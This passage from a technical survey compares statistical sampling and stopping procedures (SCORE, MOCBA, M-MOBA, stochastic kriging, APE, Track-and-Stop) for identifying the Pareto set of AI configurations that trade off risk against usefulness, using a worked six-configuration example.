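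The limit may be a poor approximation even with a hundred candidates. Feldman and Hunter measured how strongly each possible mistake limits the best decay rate. In one randomly generated problem with 100 candidates, nine of them in the Pareto set, false exclusions accounted for about 74% of the total influence. In other tests, their influence faded as the list grew, but more slowly when most of the dominated candidates clustered far behind the Pareto front. AI configurations seem likely to cluster this way too if a developer's list includes many old or plainly inferior versions.

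### SCORE and its tests

*SCORE* (sampling criteria for optimization using rate estimators) uses the limit only for the dominated configurations, whose scores determine how their part of the budget is divided among them. A small optimization then sets the shares of the Pareto configurations. It includes every possible false exclusion among the Pareto configurations, but at most two false inclusions for each phantom point, those of the closest dominated configurations. Its size therefore depends on the number of Pareto configurations, not on the total number of configurations. In the six-configuration example, the resulting decay rate is within 2% of the best.

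Feldman and Hunter compared allocations on ten random problems of each size, calculating the shares from the true values. The table gives average decay rates, multiplied by 10,000, and the time needed to calculate the shares once.

| Candidates | Best | SCORE | MOCBA | Equal | Time for best | Time for SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54.96 | 52.52 | 0.04 | 13.43 | 0.07 s | 0.04 s |
| 100 | 12.97 | 11.31 | 2.47 | 0.66 | 0.5 s | 0.06 s |
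| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 18 min | 0.13 s |
| 10,000 | not solved | 0.11 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | over 6 hours | 0.92 s |

With SCORE, the misclassification probability decays at a rate within about 15% of the best wherever the best rate is known, and SCORE's advantage over equal allocation grows with the number of candidates. The figures for MOCBA are hard to interpret because its formulas can give a candidate no runs, which makes the decay rate zero. This is less of a problem for the sequential procedure, which gives every candidate pilot runs.

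Simulations of the sequential procedures show a much smaller difference. Feldman and Hunter ran each procedure 10,000 times on the problem with 100 candidates, and the procedures all misclassified similar percentages of candidates. MOCBA was particularly good at avoiding false exclusions but less good at avoiding false inclusions. SCORE stayed close to the procedure that solves the full problem, even though false exclusions mattered far more here than they do in the limit SCORE assumes.

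An evaluator with six or even 20 configurations doesn't need SCORE for its speed. Solving the full two-objective problem at that size takes less than a tenth of a second, far less than a single attempt at a simulated network attack.

### Correlation between risk and usefulness within a run

When one run yields both scores, their errors may be correlated. This changes the probability of a mistake that requires favorable errors on both scores, such as D's. If favorable errors on risk and usefulness tend to occur together, D is more likely to be misclassified than if the errors were independent.

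Let $a$ and $b$ be D's distances from the phantom point on risk and failure, each in standard deviations of a single run, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between D's two results within a run. As long as both $a>\rho b$ and $b>\rho a$, the score becomes

$$S=\frac{a^2-2\rho ab+b^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}.$$

Otherwise, luck on the harder score is enough, because it usually comes with enough luck on the other. The score is then half the square of the larger distance.

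With $\rho=0.5$, D's score falls from 0.00285 to 0.0020, and E gets 3.9 times as many runs as D instead of 5.6. With $\rho=-0.2$, E gets 6.9 times as many. Both values of $\rho$ are near the limits for pass-or-fail results with D's rates, which are about −0.24 and 0.56. A negative correlation is plausible for agents that sometimes break down early.

E's score doesn't change, because misclassifying E requires a favorable error only in its risk estimate. The correlation within C's runs doesn't affect false inclusions either, because every phantom point takes its two coordinates from different configurations, whose errors are independent if the evaluator tests them separately. That assumption fails if the evaluator tests all the configurations on the same sample of tasks. Feldman and Hunter don't model this case in their formulas, though they allow evaluators to use their procedure with shared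 randomness.

Ignoring the correlation between a candidate's scores makes the misclassification probability fall moderately slower. In Feldman and Hunter's problems, where the correlation ranged from −0.81 to 0.80, allocations calculated as if the scores were independent had a decay rate 9% to 19% below the best. The gap showed no steady trend as the number of candidates grew from 20 to 1,000. If risk and usefulness are measured in separate tests, there is no such correlation to model.

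### Three or more objectives

The exact decay rate becomes much harder to calculate if a developer adds cost or speed as a third objective, or counts two kinds of danger separately. To enter the estimated set, a dominated configuration must appear to beat each of the $p$ Pareto configurations on at least one of $d$ objectives, and there are $d^p$ ways to choose one objective for each Pareto configuration. Applegate and colleagues calculate the exact rate by brute force, listing every combination. With three objectives and 30 candidates, 10 of them Pareto-optimal, there are $20\times3^{10}$ combinations, or about 1.2 million, and the solver has to recalculate the rate for each one every time it adjusts the shares.

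Phantom points still exist with more objectives, but they no longer give the exact rate. Applegate and colleagues illustrate this with two Pareto designs, at (2, 2.5, 5) and (5, 3, 2), and a dominated one at (6, 5.3, 8). All three have a variance of 1 and receive equal shares of the samples. One phantom point has a finite coordinate only on the second objective, 2.5, taken from the first design. The most likely way for the dominated design to beat 2.5 is for noise to bring both estimates to their midpoint, 3.9. The probability of this decays at a rate of 0.653.

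However, the second Pareto design, at 3 on that objective, would still be ahead of the dominated one and exclude it. A further error must therefore favor the dominated design, most likely on the first objective, where it trails the second design by 1. That raises the true rate to 0.737. This can't happen with two objectives, because the first design would have to fall behind the second on one score, and the second would then appear to dominate it, a mistake already on the list.

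*MO-SCORE*, the multi-objective version of SCORE, does not correct this inaccuracy. It first finds the phantom points with an algorithm that sweeps through the objectives one at a time. It then divides the runs among the dominated designs by their scores, as with two objectives. For the Pareto designs, it solves a reduced problem that keeps only the closest comparisons, including those between Pareto designs. A simpler version, *iMO-SCORE*, treats the objectives as independent, so every rate is a sum of one-objective terms like the two-term formula above. Applegate and colleagues recommend it for long lists with four or more objectives, where modelling correlation takes more time and helps less.

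Their comparison includes several procedures by Li and colleagues, who used the same theory to revise MOCBA in 2018. Li and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on the decay rate rather than calculating it exactly, and they choose the shares that maximize the lower bound. The three resulting allocations, MOCBA*, MOCBA# and MOCBA+, differ in how far they simplify the problem.

MOCBA# can match MO-SCORE on small problems. In ten random problems with three objectives and 10 designs, five of them in the Pareto set, the median decay rates were 0.00950 for the exact optimum, 0.00925 for MO-SCORE, 0.00931 for MOCBA#, 0.00736 for MOCBA+ and 0.00393 for equal allocation. iMO-SCORE, which ignores correlation, reached only 0.00696, about a quarter less than MO-SCORE. Replacing only the exact rate with the phantom approximation barely lowered the decay rate.

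The computing times differ far more. For these 10 designs, MO-SCORE took a median of 0.03 seconds, the phantom version of the full problem 0.05 seconds, MOCBA+ 9 seconds, the exact optimum under two minutes, and MOCBA# nearly six minutes. MOCBA* took 24 seconds on a problem with only three designs, and Applegate and colleagues report no times for it on larger problems.

With 500 designs, 10 of them in the Pareto set, MO-SCORE took 0.15 seconds and MOCBA+ took about six minutes. MO-SCORE's decay rate was nearly six times that of MOCBA+ and almost 190 times that of equal allocation. iMO-SCORE did slightly better than MO-SCORE here, so modelling correlation no longer helped.

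A large Pareto set removes much of this speed advantage, because the number of phantom points grows quickly. In problems with five objectives and 2,000 designs, a median of 356 designs belonged to the Pareto set and there were 5,618 phantom points. iMO-SCORE took more than 13 minutes on these problems, while the original MOCBA took less than two. Feldman's doctoral thesis, *Sampling Laws for Multi-Objective Simulation Optimization on Finite Sets*, takes another approach for more than three objectives, combining them into single weighted scores to describe the false inclusions.

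### The 25-design simulations

These gains in decay rate mostly shrink when the procedures have to estimate the true scores as they go. On the 25-design problem from the last section, Applegate and colleagues found that MO-SCORE and iMO-SCORE performed almost exactly like the phantom version of the full problem. All three selected a wrong set slightly less often than MOCBA+, which in turn did so slightly less often than MOCBA. The comparison with MOCBA+ is the least certain because its updates took up to eight minutes each, so it was run 1,000 times while the others were run 10,000 times.

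The best allocation for this problem gives 83% of the runs to five of the 25 designs. Two of these are Pareto designs, and the other three are dominated designs just behind them. The other three Pareto designs get about 2.4% each, and most of the remaining dominated designs get less than 1% each.

The supplement to the paper reports a decay rate of 0.0375 for the phantom, MO-SCORE and iMO-SCORE allocations and 0.0025 for MOCBA+. A fifteenfold difference would be hard to reconcile with such similar results in the simulations, and it doesn't fit the shares in the same table. One dominated design trails a Pareto design by only 2 on the objective where it comes closest, and its results have a variance of 64. With the shares that the phantom allocation gives to these two designs, the decay rate for that mistake is

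$$\frac{2^2}{2\times64\times(1/0.208+1/0.143)}\approx0.0027,$$

and the rate for the whole problem can't be higher than that. The same calculation gives about 0.0025 for both MO-SCORE and MOCBA+, so the large difference is probably an error in the table. For equal allocation it gives 0.0006, about a quarter of the best rate.

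## Choosing the next run by its expected effect on the Pareto set

SCORE looks for the best long-run shares, but an evaluator can instead decide only where the next batch of runs should go. Branke and Zhang (2015), in *A New Myopic Sequential Sampling Algorithm for Multi-Objective Problems*, give that batch to the configuration whose new results are most likely to change the estimated Pareto set. They reason that a batch that leaves the set unchanged has no value, because the evaluator would have reported the same set without it. Their procedure is called M-MOBA (myopic multi-objective budget allocation), where "myopic" means that it considers only the next batch.

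### Where the next average could land

M-MOBA takes the same Bayesian view of the true rates as the performance index. If a configuration that has had $n$ runs gets $\tau$ more, its new average will land somewhere around the old one, with standard deviation

$$s=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{n(n+\tau)}}.$$

This allows for both the noise in the new runs and the uncertainty about the true rate. Branke and Zhang use a Student $t$ distribution because $\sigma$ is an estimate, but after 200 runs a normal distribution gives nearly the same answer. The other configurations get no new runs, so their averages do not change.

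In the invented example, again after 200 pairs of runs per configuration and with observed rates equal to the true ones, configuration C is at (0.10, 0.20) on a chart with risk on the horizontal axis and failure on the vertical axis. The estimated set stays the same as long as C's new average lands within a rectangle around that point. The rectangle's left side is at B's risk rate, 0.06, and its bottom is at F's failure rate, 0.18. C would dominate B if it moved past the left side, and F if it moved past the bottom. The right side and top are at E's risk and failure rates, 0.11 and 0.22. If C moved past either of these, it would no longer dominate E, and E would enter the set.

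To find this rectangle, the procedure removes C, computes the Pareto set of the remaining configurations (A, B, E and F), and takes the nearest rate on each side of C's. For a batch of 100 pairs, $s$ is about 0.012 for C's risk and 0.016 for its failure rate. C's risk stays between 0.06 and 0.11 with probability 0.79, and its failure rate stays between 0.18 and 0.22 with probability 0.78. If the two scores are independent, C stays in the rectangle with probability $0.79\times0.78\approx0.62$, so the batch changes the set with probability 0.38.

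The region has a different shape for the other configurations. Removing F would not bring any dominated configuration into the set, so F can move anywhere in the gaps of the staircase formed by A, B and C without changing the set. In practice, F changes the set only if its failure rate rises to C's 0.20. E is outside the set and changes it only by leaving the area above and to the right of the staircase.

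| Configuration | Most likely way to change the set | Probability, 100 pairs | Probability, 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none is likely | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | none is likely | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | stops dominating E | 0.38 | 0.077 |
| D | appears better than C on risk and B on failure | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| E | appears better than C on risk | 0.31 | 0.078 |
| F | appears no better than C on failure | 0.10 | 0.007 |

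With batches of 100 pairs, C gets the first batch. If the observed rates stayed the same, three of the first six batches would go to C, two to E and one to F. The probability that C beats E on both observed rates would then rise from 0.43 to 0.53, and the probability that C wrongly appears to dominate F would fall from 0.305 to 0.24. The MOCBA update for the same example reached 0.52 and 0.25 with slightly more runs, so the two methods perform similarly here.

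### Tests against equal allocation and MOCBA

Branke and Zhang tested M-MOBA on two standard problems with two objectives. They gave every design five pilot runs, then added one run at a time, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

The first problem has three designs, whose scores have a standard deviation of 5, and a budget of 500 runs. M-MOBA found the right set about as often as MOCBA and generally more often than equal allocation. Given the true scores, equal allocation would return a wrong set about 24% of the time after 100 runs and 3% after 500, so there was little room to improve on it by the end.

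The second problem is harder. It has 16 designs, seven of them in the Pareto set, and some neighbours in the set differ by only 0.2 to 0.4 on each objective, while the standard deviation is 2. Even after the full 4,000 runs, equal allocation would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. M-MOBA beat a simplified form of MOCBA at every budget. It matched the full form at small budgets and was slightly worse at large ones, although Branke and Zhang had to read MOCBA's results off a published graph. M-MOBA did better in a later comparison that used MOCBA's own code under identical settings, most clearly at around 1,600 runs. In both comparisons, M-MOBA did better relative to MOCBA when the budget was small.

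### What one step ahead can miss

On the 16-design problem, M-MOBA initially got stuck after about 1,000 runs. Every probability of a change in the Pareto set had rounded to zero, as MOCBA's error bounds eventually do, so the procedure gave every further run to the first design on the list. Branke and Zhang fixed this by calculating the probabilities as if the next batch had ten runs, while still adding one run at a time. If all the probabilities were still zero, they switched to equal allocation.

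With pass-or-fail results, the probabilities can be exactly zero much earlier. After 200 runs each, E has 22 dangerous runs and C has 20. Even if E's next 19 runs are all safe, its risk rate will still be above C's. In the example, no single pair of runs from any configuration can change the estimated set. A procedure that considers only the next pair would therefore assign no value to any further run, although the set is far from certain.

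This makes the probability of a change a poor stopping rule. Suppose an evaluator stops when no batch of 20 pairs has at least a 10% chance of changing the set. According to the table's last column, this evaluator would stop at once, although the index calculated earlier gives E about an even chance of belonging to the set. A low probability may only mean that the batch is small. One remedy is to calculate the probabilities for a much larger batch, perhaps the whole remaining budget, before deciding to stop.

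Planning several steps ahead would avoid the problem, but it requires working backwards from every possible sequence of future results. *Ranking and Selection as Stochastic Control* (2017) formulates the single-objective problem this way but also optimizes only one step ahead, because the full calculation grows too fast. The resulting policy is not guaranteed to be optimal.

Myopia also affects how M-MOBA divides a large budget. When $n$ is much larger than $\tau$, the standard deviation $s$ is roughly $\sigma\sqrt\tau/n$. M-MOBA keeps the probabilities of a change roughly equal across configurations, so with the normal approximation, the number of runs is proportional to $\sigma/d$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest change in the set. In OCBA, it is proportional to $(\sigma/d)^2$. M-MOBA therefore gives close comparisons a smaller share of the runs, which helps when the difference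 is too small to matter but reduces accuracy when the evaluator wants exactly the right set.

In the example, the long-run shares would be about 30% each for C and E, 19% for F, 13% for D, 6% for B and 4% for A. The misclassification probability would then fall at about 70% of the best possible rate, compared with 40% under equal allocation. This may partly explain why M-MOBA's advantage fades as the budget grows.

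### When a change in the set matters little

M-MOBA counts every change in the set equally, though losing F would matter little to the many developers who would prefer C anyway. If C's estimated rates both fall by 0.01, C becomes a better choice but the set stays the same. *Hypervolume* reflects changes both in which configurations are in the set and in their estimated rates.

With two objectives, hypervolume is the area of the chart that the Pareto set dominates, up to a reference point that represents a bad result on both scores. Put the reference point at a risk rate of 0.30 and a failure rate of 0.50. The area then splits into four vertical strips, one starting at each Pareto configuration:

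| Strip starts at | Width (risk) | Height (failure) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.0040 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.0088 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.0450 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.0160 |
| Total | | | 0.0738 |

Without F, the last strip would be 0.30 high instead of 0.32, so the total would fall by only 0.001. Lowering both of C's rates by 0.01 would add 0.0024 to the total.

Branke, Zhang and Tao (2016), in *Multiobjective Ranking and Selection Based on Hypervolume*, propose minimizing the difference in hypervolume instead of maximizing the probability of a correct set. This difference is the area dominated by only one of the two fronts, so gains in one place can't cancel losses in another. Their variant of M-MOBA allocates the next batch to the configuration expected to change the front most by this measure.

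On the 16-design problem, the original M-MOBA was only slightly better than equal allocation by this measure, while the hypervolume variant was much better. On a ten-design problem with three borderline cases, the original version used many runs on those three and did worse than equal allocation. The hypervolume variant concentrated its runs on the four Pareto designs that contributed most to the area. But over 1,000 random problems with ten designs each, the hypervolume variant eventually found the exact set less often than equal allocation, presumably because it gave borderline designs too few runs. The choice between the two versions therefore depends on which kind of error matters to the evaluator.

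Hypervolume can also give too little weight to changes in a small risk rate. If A's risk rate were 0.04 instead of 0.02, the area would fall by 0.002, less than it gains when C improves by 0.01 on both scores. But A's risk would have doubled, which would matter a great deal to a developer who chose A for its safety. Moving the reference point changes these weights. If it were at a risk rate of 0.20, for example, F would lie beyond it and contribute nothing. An evaluator could also measure risk on a logarithmic scale, so that a doubling counts equally at any level of risk.

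Another variant of M-MOBA uses an indifference zone. It sorts configurations into four ordered grades: clearly dominated, borderline dominated, borderline non-dominated and clearly non-dominated. A borderline configuration would switch between dominated and non-dominated if both its scores moved by the chosen tolerance. A classification counts as an error only if it is off by more than one grade. With a tolerance of 0.015 on both scores, E is borderline dominated and the other five configurations are not borderline. Classifying E as borderline non-dominated is therefore not an error, but classifying it as clearly non-dominated is.

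The intermediate grades are included because a simple tolerance only moves the boundary, and a configuration close to the new boundary can use up just as many runs. In a test with 13 similar designs, the original M-MOBA did worse than equal allocation when judged by the four grades, while the indifference-zone variant did well. Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues note that this variant is limited to two objectives and requires a lot of computation.

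Another variant tests one objective of one configuration at a time, which suits evaluations with separate risk and usefulness tests. On the 16-design problem, it found the right set more often than the paired version throughout. In the example, 100 usefulness runs of C or 100 risk runs of E would each change the set with probability 0.22, while 100 runs of D on either test would almost never change it. If one test costs more than the other, the evaluator can divide each probability by the cost of the batch.

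### Sharing information between similar configurations

The procedures so far treat a run of one configuration as no evidence about any other. That wastes information when a developer compares several settings of one safeguard, such as the threshold at which a filter blocks a request. The risk rates at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 are probably close, so a run at either threshold is evidence about both.

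*Stochastic kriging* is a statistical model that uses this similarity. It treats the result of a run at setting $x$ as

$$\beta+M(x)+\varepsilon,$$

where $\beta$ is an overall average, $M(x)$ is an unknown smooth curve and $\varepsilon$ is the noise in that run. The noise can be larger at some settings than at others. In the version that Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues use, the correlation between the curve's values at $x$ and $x'$ is $\exp[-((x-x')/\ell)^2]$ when the settings differ in one number. The length $\ell$, which the procedure estimates from the data, determines how quickly the similarity fades. The model's prediction for a setting combines its own observed average with those of its neighbours, and gives more weight to averages from many runs.

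Suppose two neighbouring thresholds have had 200 risk runs each and show risk rates of 0.06 and 0.10. Let the overall average be 0.10, the standard deviation of the curve 0.05, the correlation between the two thresholds 0.9 and the variance of a single run 0.09. The model then predicts rates of about 0.075 and 0.089. The standard error at each threshold falls from 0.021 to 0.017, which would otherwise take about 315 runs at that threshold.

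The procedure of Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues, called SK-MORS, compares the observed averages with the predictions and scores each configuration on two criteria:

- The *expected hypervolume difference* is the change in the hypervolume of the observed front when the prediction replaces the configuration's observed average.
- The *posterior distance* is
$$\sqrt{\sum_k\bigl(|\bar g_k-\tilde g_k|+\tilde s_k\bigr)^2},$$
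where $\bar g_k$ is the observed average on objective $k$, $\tilde g_k$ is the prediction and $\tilde s_k$ is the prediction's standard error.

The first criterion favours configurations that could move the front. It is zero when the average and the prediction both lie behind the front, even if the configuration truly belongs in the Pareto set. The second criterion can still favour such a configuration if its estimates disagree or are uncertain. SK-MORS finds the configurations that no other beats on both criteria and gives them one run each, starting with those that have had the fewest, until the round's budget is used up. Before each round, an optional screening step sets aside configurations that look inferior even after allowing for three standard deviations of error.

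Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues tested SK-MORS on three artificial problems with 100 candidates each. Each candidate received five pilot runs, and each of the 15 or 30 rounds that followed added 100 runs in total. Over 30 repetitions, SK-MORS approached a correct classification of all candidates much faster than equal allocation or MOCBA. MOCBA was not clearly better than equal allocation on every problem. The stricter of two screening rules saved more computation but did worse when noise was high, probably because it sometimes set aside true Pareto configurations.

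Much of the gain seems to come from the predictions rather than the choice of runs. On one of these problems, the researchers kept the runs chosen by equal allocation and MOCBA and used kriging only to identify the final set. Both methods improved greatly, though SK-MORS still did better. An evaluator could therefore get part of the benefit by fitting the kriging model after an equal allocation. Using the predictions in MOCBA's allocation formulas worked badly, perhaps because the researchers substituted the prediction error for the variance of the runs, which the formulas are designed to use.

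Rojas Gonzalez, Jalali and Van Nieuwenhuyse, in *A multiobjective stochastic simulation optimization algorithm*, used stochastic kriging to search for good candidates and MOCBA to allocate the final runs. Kriging greatly improved the search, but MOCBA became less effective when the noise was high.

*Bayesian multi-objective optimization for stochastic simulators* (Barracosa, Bect and colleagues, 2022) tests PALS, a procedure that shares information across a grid of 441 candidates. PALS draws a box around each candidate's predicted scores, sets aside candidates whose boxes show them to be dominated, and samples the remaining candidate with the largest box. After 50,000 runs, it misclassified between 0.4% and 6.1% of the candidates, depending on the problem, compared with 0.7% to 7.6% for random sampling. It had the lowest misclassification rate of the five methods on all nine problems, but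 the comparison did not include M-MOBA, MOCBA or SCORE. Batches of 200 runs gave faster early progress than batches of up to 2,000, but batch size made no significant difference by the end.

### When the model is wrong

The predictions assume a smooth curve and can be misleading if the curve has a jump. For example, a filter may start to let through a whole class of attacks once its threshold passes some value. The true risk rates at the two thresholds above might then be 0.06 and 0.10, and predictions of 0.075 and 0.089 would hide most of the difference and make the riskier setting look safer than it is. The posterior distance offers some protection, because it directs runs to settings where the observed average and the prediction disagree, and with enough runs the prediction approaches the observed average.

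The model also needs a meaningful distance between configurations. Thresholds and token limits have one, but language models from different developers do not, nor do differently worded prompts unless the evaluator constructs one. Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues put the model's practical limit at around 15 numerical settings. They also report that using the same random inputs for every candidate is generally not recommended with stochastic kriging, but AI evaluations usually give every configuration the same tasks.

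Sharing information does not remove near-ties either. In a supply-chain problem with 93 to 125 candidates and 15 settings, SK-MORS again did better than MOCBA and equal allocation, especially when demand was very uncertain. But none of the methods got close to zero errors, even after 100 or more rounds, because several candidates performed almost identically. One repetition took about 52 seconds with SK-MORS, compared with 8 for MOCBA and 6 for equal allocation.

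## Elimination and stopping rules with proven error guarantees

None of the procedures so far has a proven bound on how often the reported set is wrong when the runs stop. Decay rates apply only as the number of runs goes to infinity, and MOCBA's stopping test relies on error estimates that it recomputes from the same noisy runs and checks again after every batch.

Repeated checking causes errors even if each check is sound. Suppose two configurations have the same risk rate, and an evaluator compares them after every run and stops once either leads by two standard errors. The chance of such a lead is about 5% at any single check, but an evaluator who keeps going is certain to see one eventually. An error guarantee therefore has to hold over all the checks at which the evaluator might stop.

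Machine-learning researchers have proved such guarantees in work on *Pareto set identification*. The number of runs these guarantees require depends mainly on each configuration's *gap*.

### The gap of a configuration

Auer, Chiang and colleagues introduced these gaps in *Pareto Front Identification from Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (2016). Let

$$m(i,j)=\min_k\,[g_k(i)-g_k(j)]$$

be the smaller of $j$'s two leads over $i$. It is positive only if $j$ is better on both scores. The gap $\Delta_i$ of a dominated configuration is the largest $m(i,j)$ over the members $j$ of the Pareto set. If both of $i$'s scores improved by that amount, no configuration would beat it on both any longer.

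C leads E by 0.01 on risk and 0.02 on failure, and no other member dominates E, so E's gap is the smaller lead, 0.01. C leads D by 0.02 on risk and 0.10 on failure, and B leads D by 0.06 on risk and 0.02 on failure. The smaller lead is 0.02 in both cases, so D's gap is 0.02.

For a member of the set, write $M(i,j)=-m(i,j)$ for $i$'s lead over $j$ on the score where $i$ does best against it. The gap is then

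$$\Delta_i=\min\Bigl(\min_{j\in\mathcal P,\,j\neq i}\min\{M(i,j),M(j,i)\},\ \min_{j\notin\mathcal P}\{\max(M(j,i),0)+\Delta_j\}\Bigr).$$

The first part measures how close $i$ is to dominating another member or being dominated by one. F beats C only on failure, by 0.02, so F's gap is 0.02. The second part is small when $i$ excludes a dominated configuration by a narrow margin. Without E on the list, C would belong to the set by a comfortable margin, but an error of 0.01 in C's risk rate can let E in, so C's gap is 0.01.

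| Configuration | Gap | What sets it | $1/\Delta^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | its lead over B on risk | 625 |
| B | 0.02 | its lead over D on failure | 2,500 |
| C | 0.01 | its lead over E on risk | 10,000 |
| D | 0.02 | the smaller lead of B or C | 2,500 |
| E | 0.01 | C's lead on risk | 10,000 |
| F | 0.02 | its lead over C on failure | 2,500 |
| Total | | | 28,125 |

The total in the last column, usually written $H$, measures the difficulty of the whole problem, but more crudely than the decay rates do. For example, B has the same gap as F because B might be needed to exclude D, although C excludes D just as well. The shares that maximize the decay rate give F 10% of the runs and B only 1.4%.

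### Elimination with intervals that hold at every check

A fixed-confidence procedure computes a confidence interval for the difference between each pair of configurations on each score. The intervals are wide enough that, with a probability of at least 95%, say, all of them contain the true differences at every check. With at least that probability, every conclusion that follows from the intervals is then correct, no matter when the evaluator draws it.

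The algorithm of Auer and colleagues uses such intervals to shorten the list:

1. Run every configuration still on the list once.
2. Reject a configuration if the intervals show that another one dominates it.
3. Accept a configuration if the intervals show that no other dominates it, and stop running it unless it might still be needed to exclude something on the list.
4. Repeat until every configuration has a verdict.

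The condition in step 3 matters for C. C leads E by 0.02 on one objective and 0.01 on the other, so the intervals show that C belongs to the set long before they show that E doesn't. But no other member dominates E, so C has to stay in the test until E is eliminated.

The number of runs is roughly proportional to $H\ln(1/\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the permitted error probability. A matching lower bound shows that no procedure with the same guarantee can do much better in general.

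*Adaptive Algorithms for Relaxed Pareto Set Identification* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2023) replaces the equal treatment of everything on the list with a more selective rule, Adaptive Pareto Exploration (APE). At each step, APE picks the most promising configuration not yet confirmed as a member and the rival most likely to dominate it, then runs whichever has had fewer runs. Early on, this favours configurations that look easy to confirm. With equal numbers of runs and observed rates equal to the true ones, APE would start with A or B, which is a poor use of the runs if the evaluator has to stop early.

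Kone and colleagues tested APE on 2,000 random problems with pass-or-fail results, five candidates and two objectives. They allowed a 10% error probability and ignored differences below 0.005. APE needed 150,844 runs on average, and the elimination algorithm needed 190,625. Each run gives a result on both objectives, like a pair in the running example. These are a lot of runs for five candidates, even allowing for the many random problems with very close rates, which raise the average.

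The width of the intervals explains much of the cost. For pass-or-fail results, APE's intervals extend on either side of the observed difference by

$$\beta_{ij}=\sqrt{\Bigl(c+\ln(4+\ln n_i)+\ln(4+\ln n_j)\Bigr)\Bigl(\frac1{n_i}+\frac1{n_j}\Bigr)},$$

where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of runs so far. For six configurations, two scores and a 5% error probability, $c$ is about 4.4. The double logarithms pay for the unlimited number of checks.

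After 200 pairs of each configuration, $\beta$ is about 0.30. The largest difference in the example is 0.23, between A and F on risk, so APE could not yet have separated any two configurations on either score. By comparison, an ordinary 95% interval for the difference in risk between C and E would extend only 0.06 either way. APE can show that C is safer than E only once $\beta$ falls below 0.01, which takes about 199,000 pairs of each if the observed rates equal the true ones. The whole example would take roughly half a million.

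### How few runs could be enough

*Sequential Learning of the Pareto Front for Multi-objective Bandits* (Crepon, Garivier and Koolen, 2024) starts from the smallest number of runs that any procedure with this guarantee could use. Any such procedure must collect enough data to rule out every alternative set of rates that has a different Pareto set. The alternatives that are hard to rule out lie close to the true rates, such as a version of the example in which C and E both have a risk rate of about 0.105 and a tiny difference decides which is lower.

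For a given allocation, each run provides a certain average amount of evidence against each alternative. If $g$ is the true set of rates, $g'$ an alternative and $\mathrm{KL}_s(g,g')$ the average evidence from one run of configuration $s$, the expected number of runs $N$ satisfies

$$E[N]\ \ge\ T^*\,(1-2\eta)\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta},\qquad \frac1{T^*}=\max_{\alpha}\ \min_{g'}\ \sum_s\alpha_s\,\mathrm{KL}_s(g,g').$$

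The minimum picks out the alternative that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum chooses the shares that deal with it best.

With normal results and known variances, the sum equals the decay rate of a mistake. For instance, Crepon and colleagues' formula for removing a point from the Pareto set matches the decay rate of a false exclusion. The best shares are therefore the same for both problems, and $T^*$ is the reciprocal of the best decay rate. In the example, $T^*$ is $1/0.000109$, or about 9,200, so a 5% error probability requires at least 24,000 pairs on average.

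If an evaluator knew the best shares and fixed the budget in advance, 12,500 pairs would bring the chance that E beats C on risk down to 5%. This is consistent with the lower bound, which applies to procedures that keep the error below 5% however small the true difference is. This evaluator's error would exceed 5% if the difference were smaller than 0.01.

The lower bound can also guide sampling. Crepon and colleagues use Track-and-Stop, which estimates the rates, moves the shares a small step towards the best ones for those estimates, and keeps giving every configuration some runs. It stops when the accumulated evidence against the nearest alternative passes a threshold. That alternative is hard to find because a dominated configuration can enter the Pareto set in many ways. Their algorithm avoids checking all of them, and its computing time per step grows like $Kp^d$ for $K$ configurations,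 $p$ of them in the Pareto set, and $d$ objectives.

Track-and-Stop was tested on data from a Covid-19 booster trial, with 20 vaccination strategies, three measures of immune response and two strategies in the Pareto set. At a permitted error of 10%, it needed 17,909 simulated measurements on average, compared with about 39,000 for APE and a lower bound of about 3,700. The real trial had 2,883 participants.

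Part of the saving over APE probably comes from the stopping thresholds. Crepon and colleagues used a simplified threshold for Track-and-Stop that they call less rigorous than APE's. Kone and colleagues had also relaxed APE's threshold, by leaving out the correction for multiple comparisons. Even so, Track-and-Stop made no mistakes in 2,000 repetitions, when the 10% limit allowed 200, and APE's error rate was also well below 10%. Both procedures are much more cautious than they need to be on problems like this one.

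*Pareto Set Identification With Posterior Sampling* (2024) calls a procedure *asymptotically optimal* if it matches the lower bound as the permitted error probability shrinks towards zero. At error probabilities of 5% or 10%, other terms still matter, as the fivefold difference between 3,700 and 17,909 shows.

### Accepting a near-optimal or partial answer

Much of this effort goes into differences that may not matter to the developer. Kone and colleagues' 2023 paper describes three weaker goals, and changing APE's stopping rule adapts it to any of them.

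The first, which goes back to Auer and colleagues, requires the reported set to contain the whole Pareto set, but lets it include dominated configurations that would no longer be dominated if all their scores improved by $\varepsilon_1$. *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) similarly guarantees that the reported set contains the whole Pareto set and no configuration that another beats by $\varepsilon$ on every objective.

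With $\varepsilon_1=0.02$, the evaluator may report E or leave it out. The worst-case theorem for APE treats gaps smaller than $\varepsilon_1$ as equal to it, so the upper limit on the number of pairs falls from about 6.0 million to 2.8 million. But if the observed rates equal the true ones, APE still needs 199,000 pairs each of C and E. It can decide whether to report E once the intervals show either that C dominates E or that E trails C by less than 0.02 on at least one score. The observed gap of 0.01 is halfway between zero and 0.02, so both conclusions need an interval of the same width. The tolerance must exceed 0.02 to reduce the number of pairs needed here. At 0.03, about 49,000 pairs of each would be enough.

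This tolerance also allows D into the reported set, although D has twice B's risk rate and a higher failure rate. A developer could therefore pick a needlessly dangerous configuration even though the guarantee holds.

The second goal instead lets the evaluator omit a member of the Pareto set if a reported configuration comes within $\varepsilon_2$ of it on every score where the omitted one is better. If $\varepsilon_1=0$ as well, no dominated configuration may be reported.

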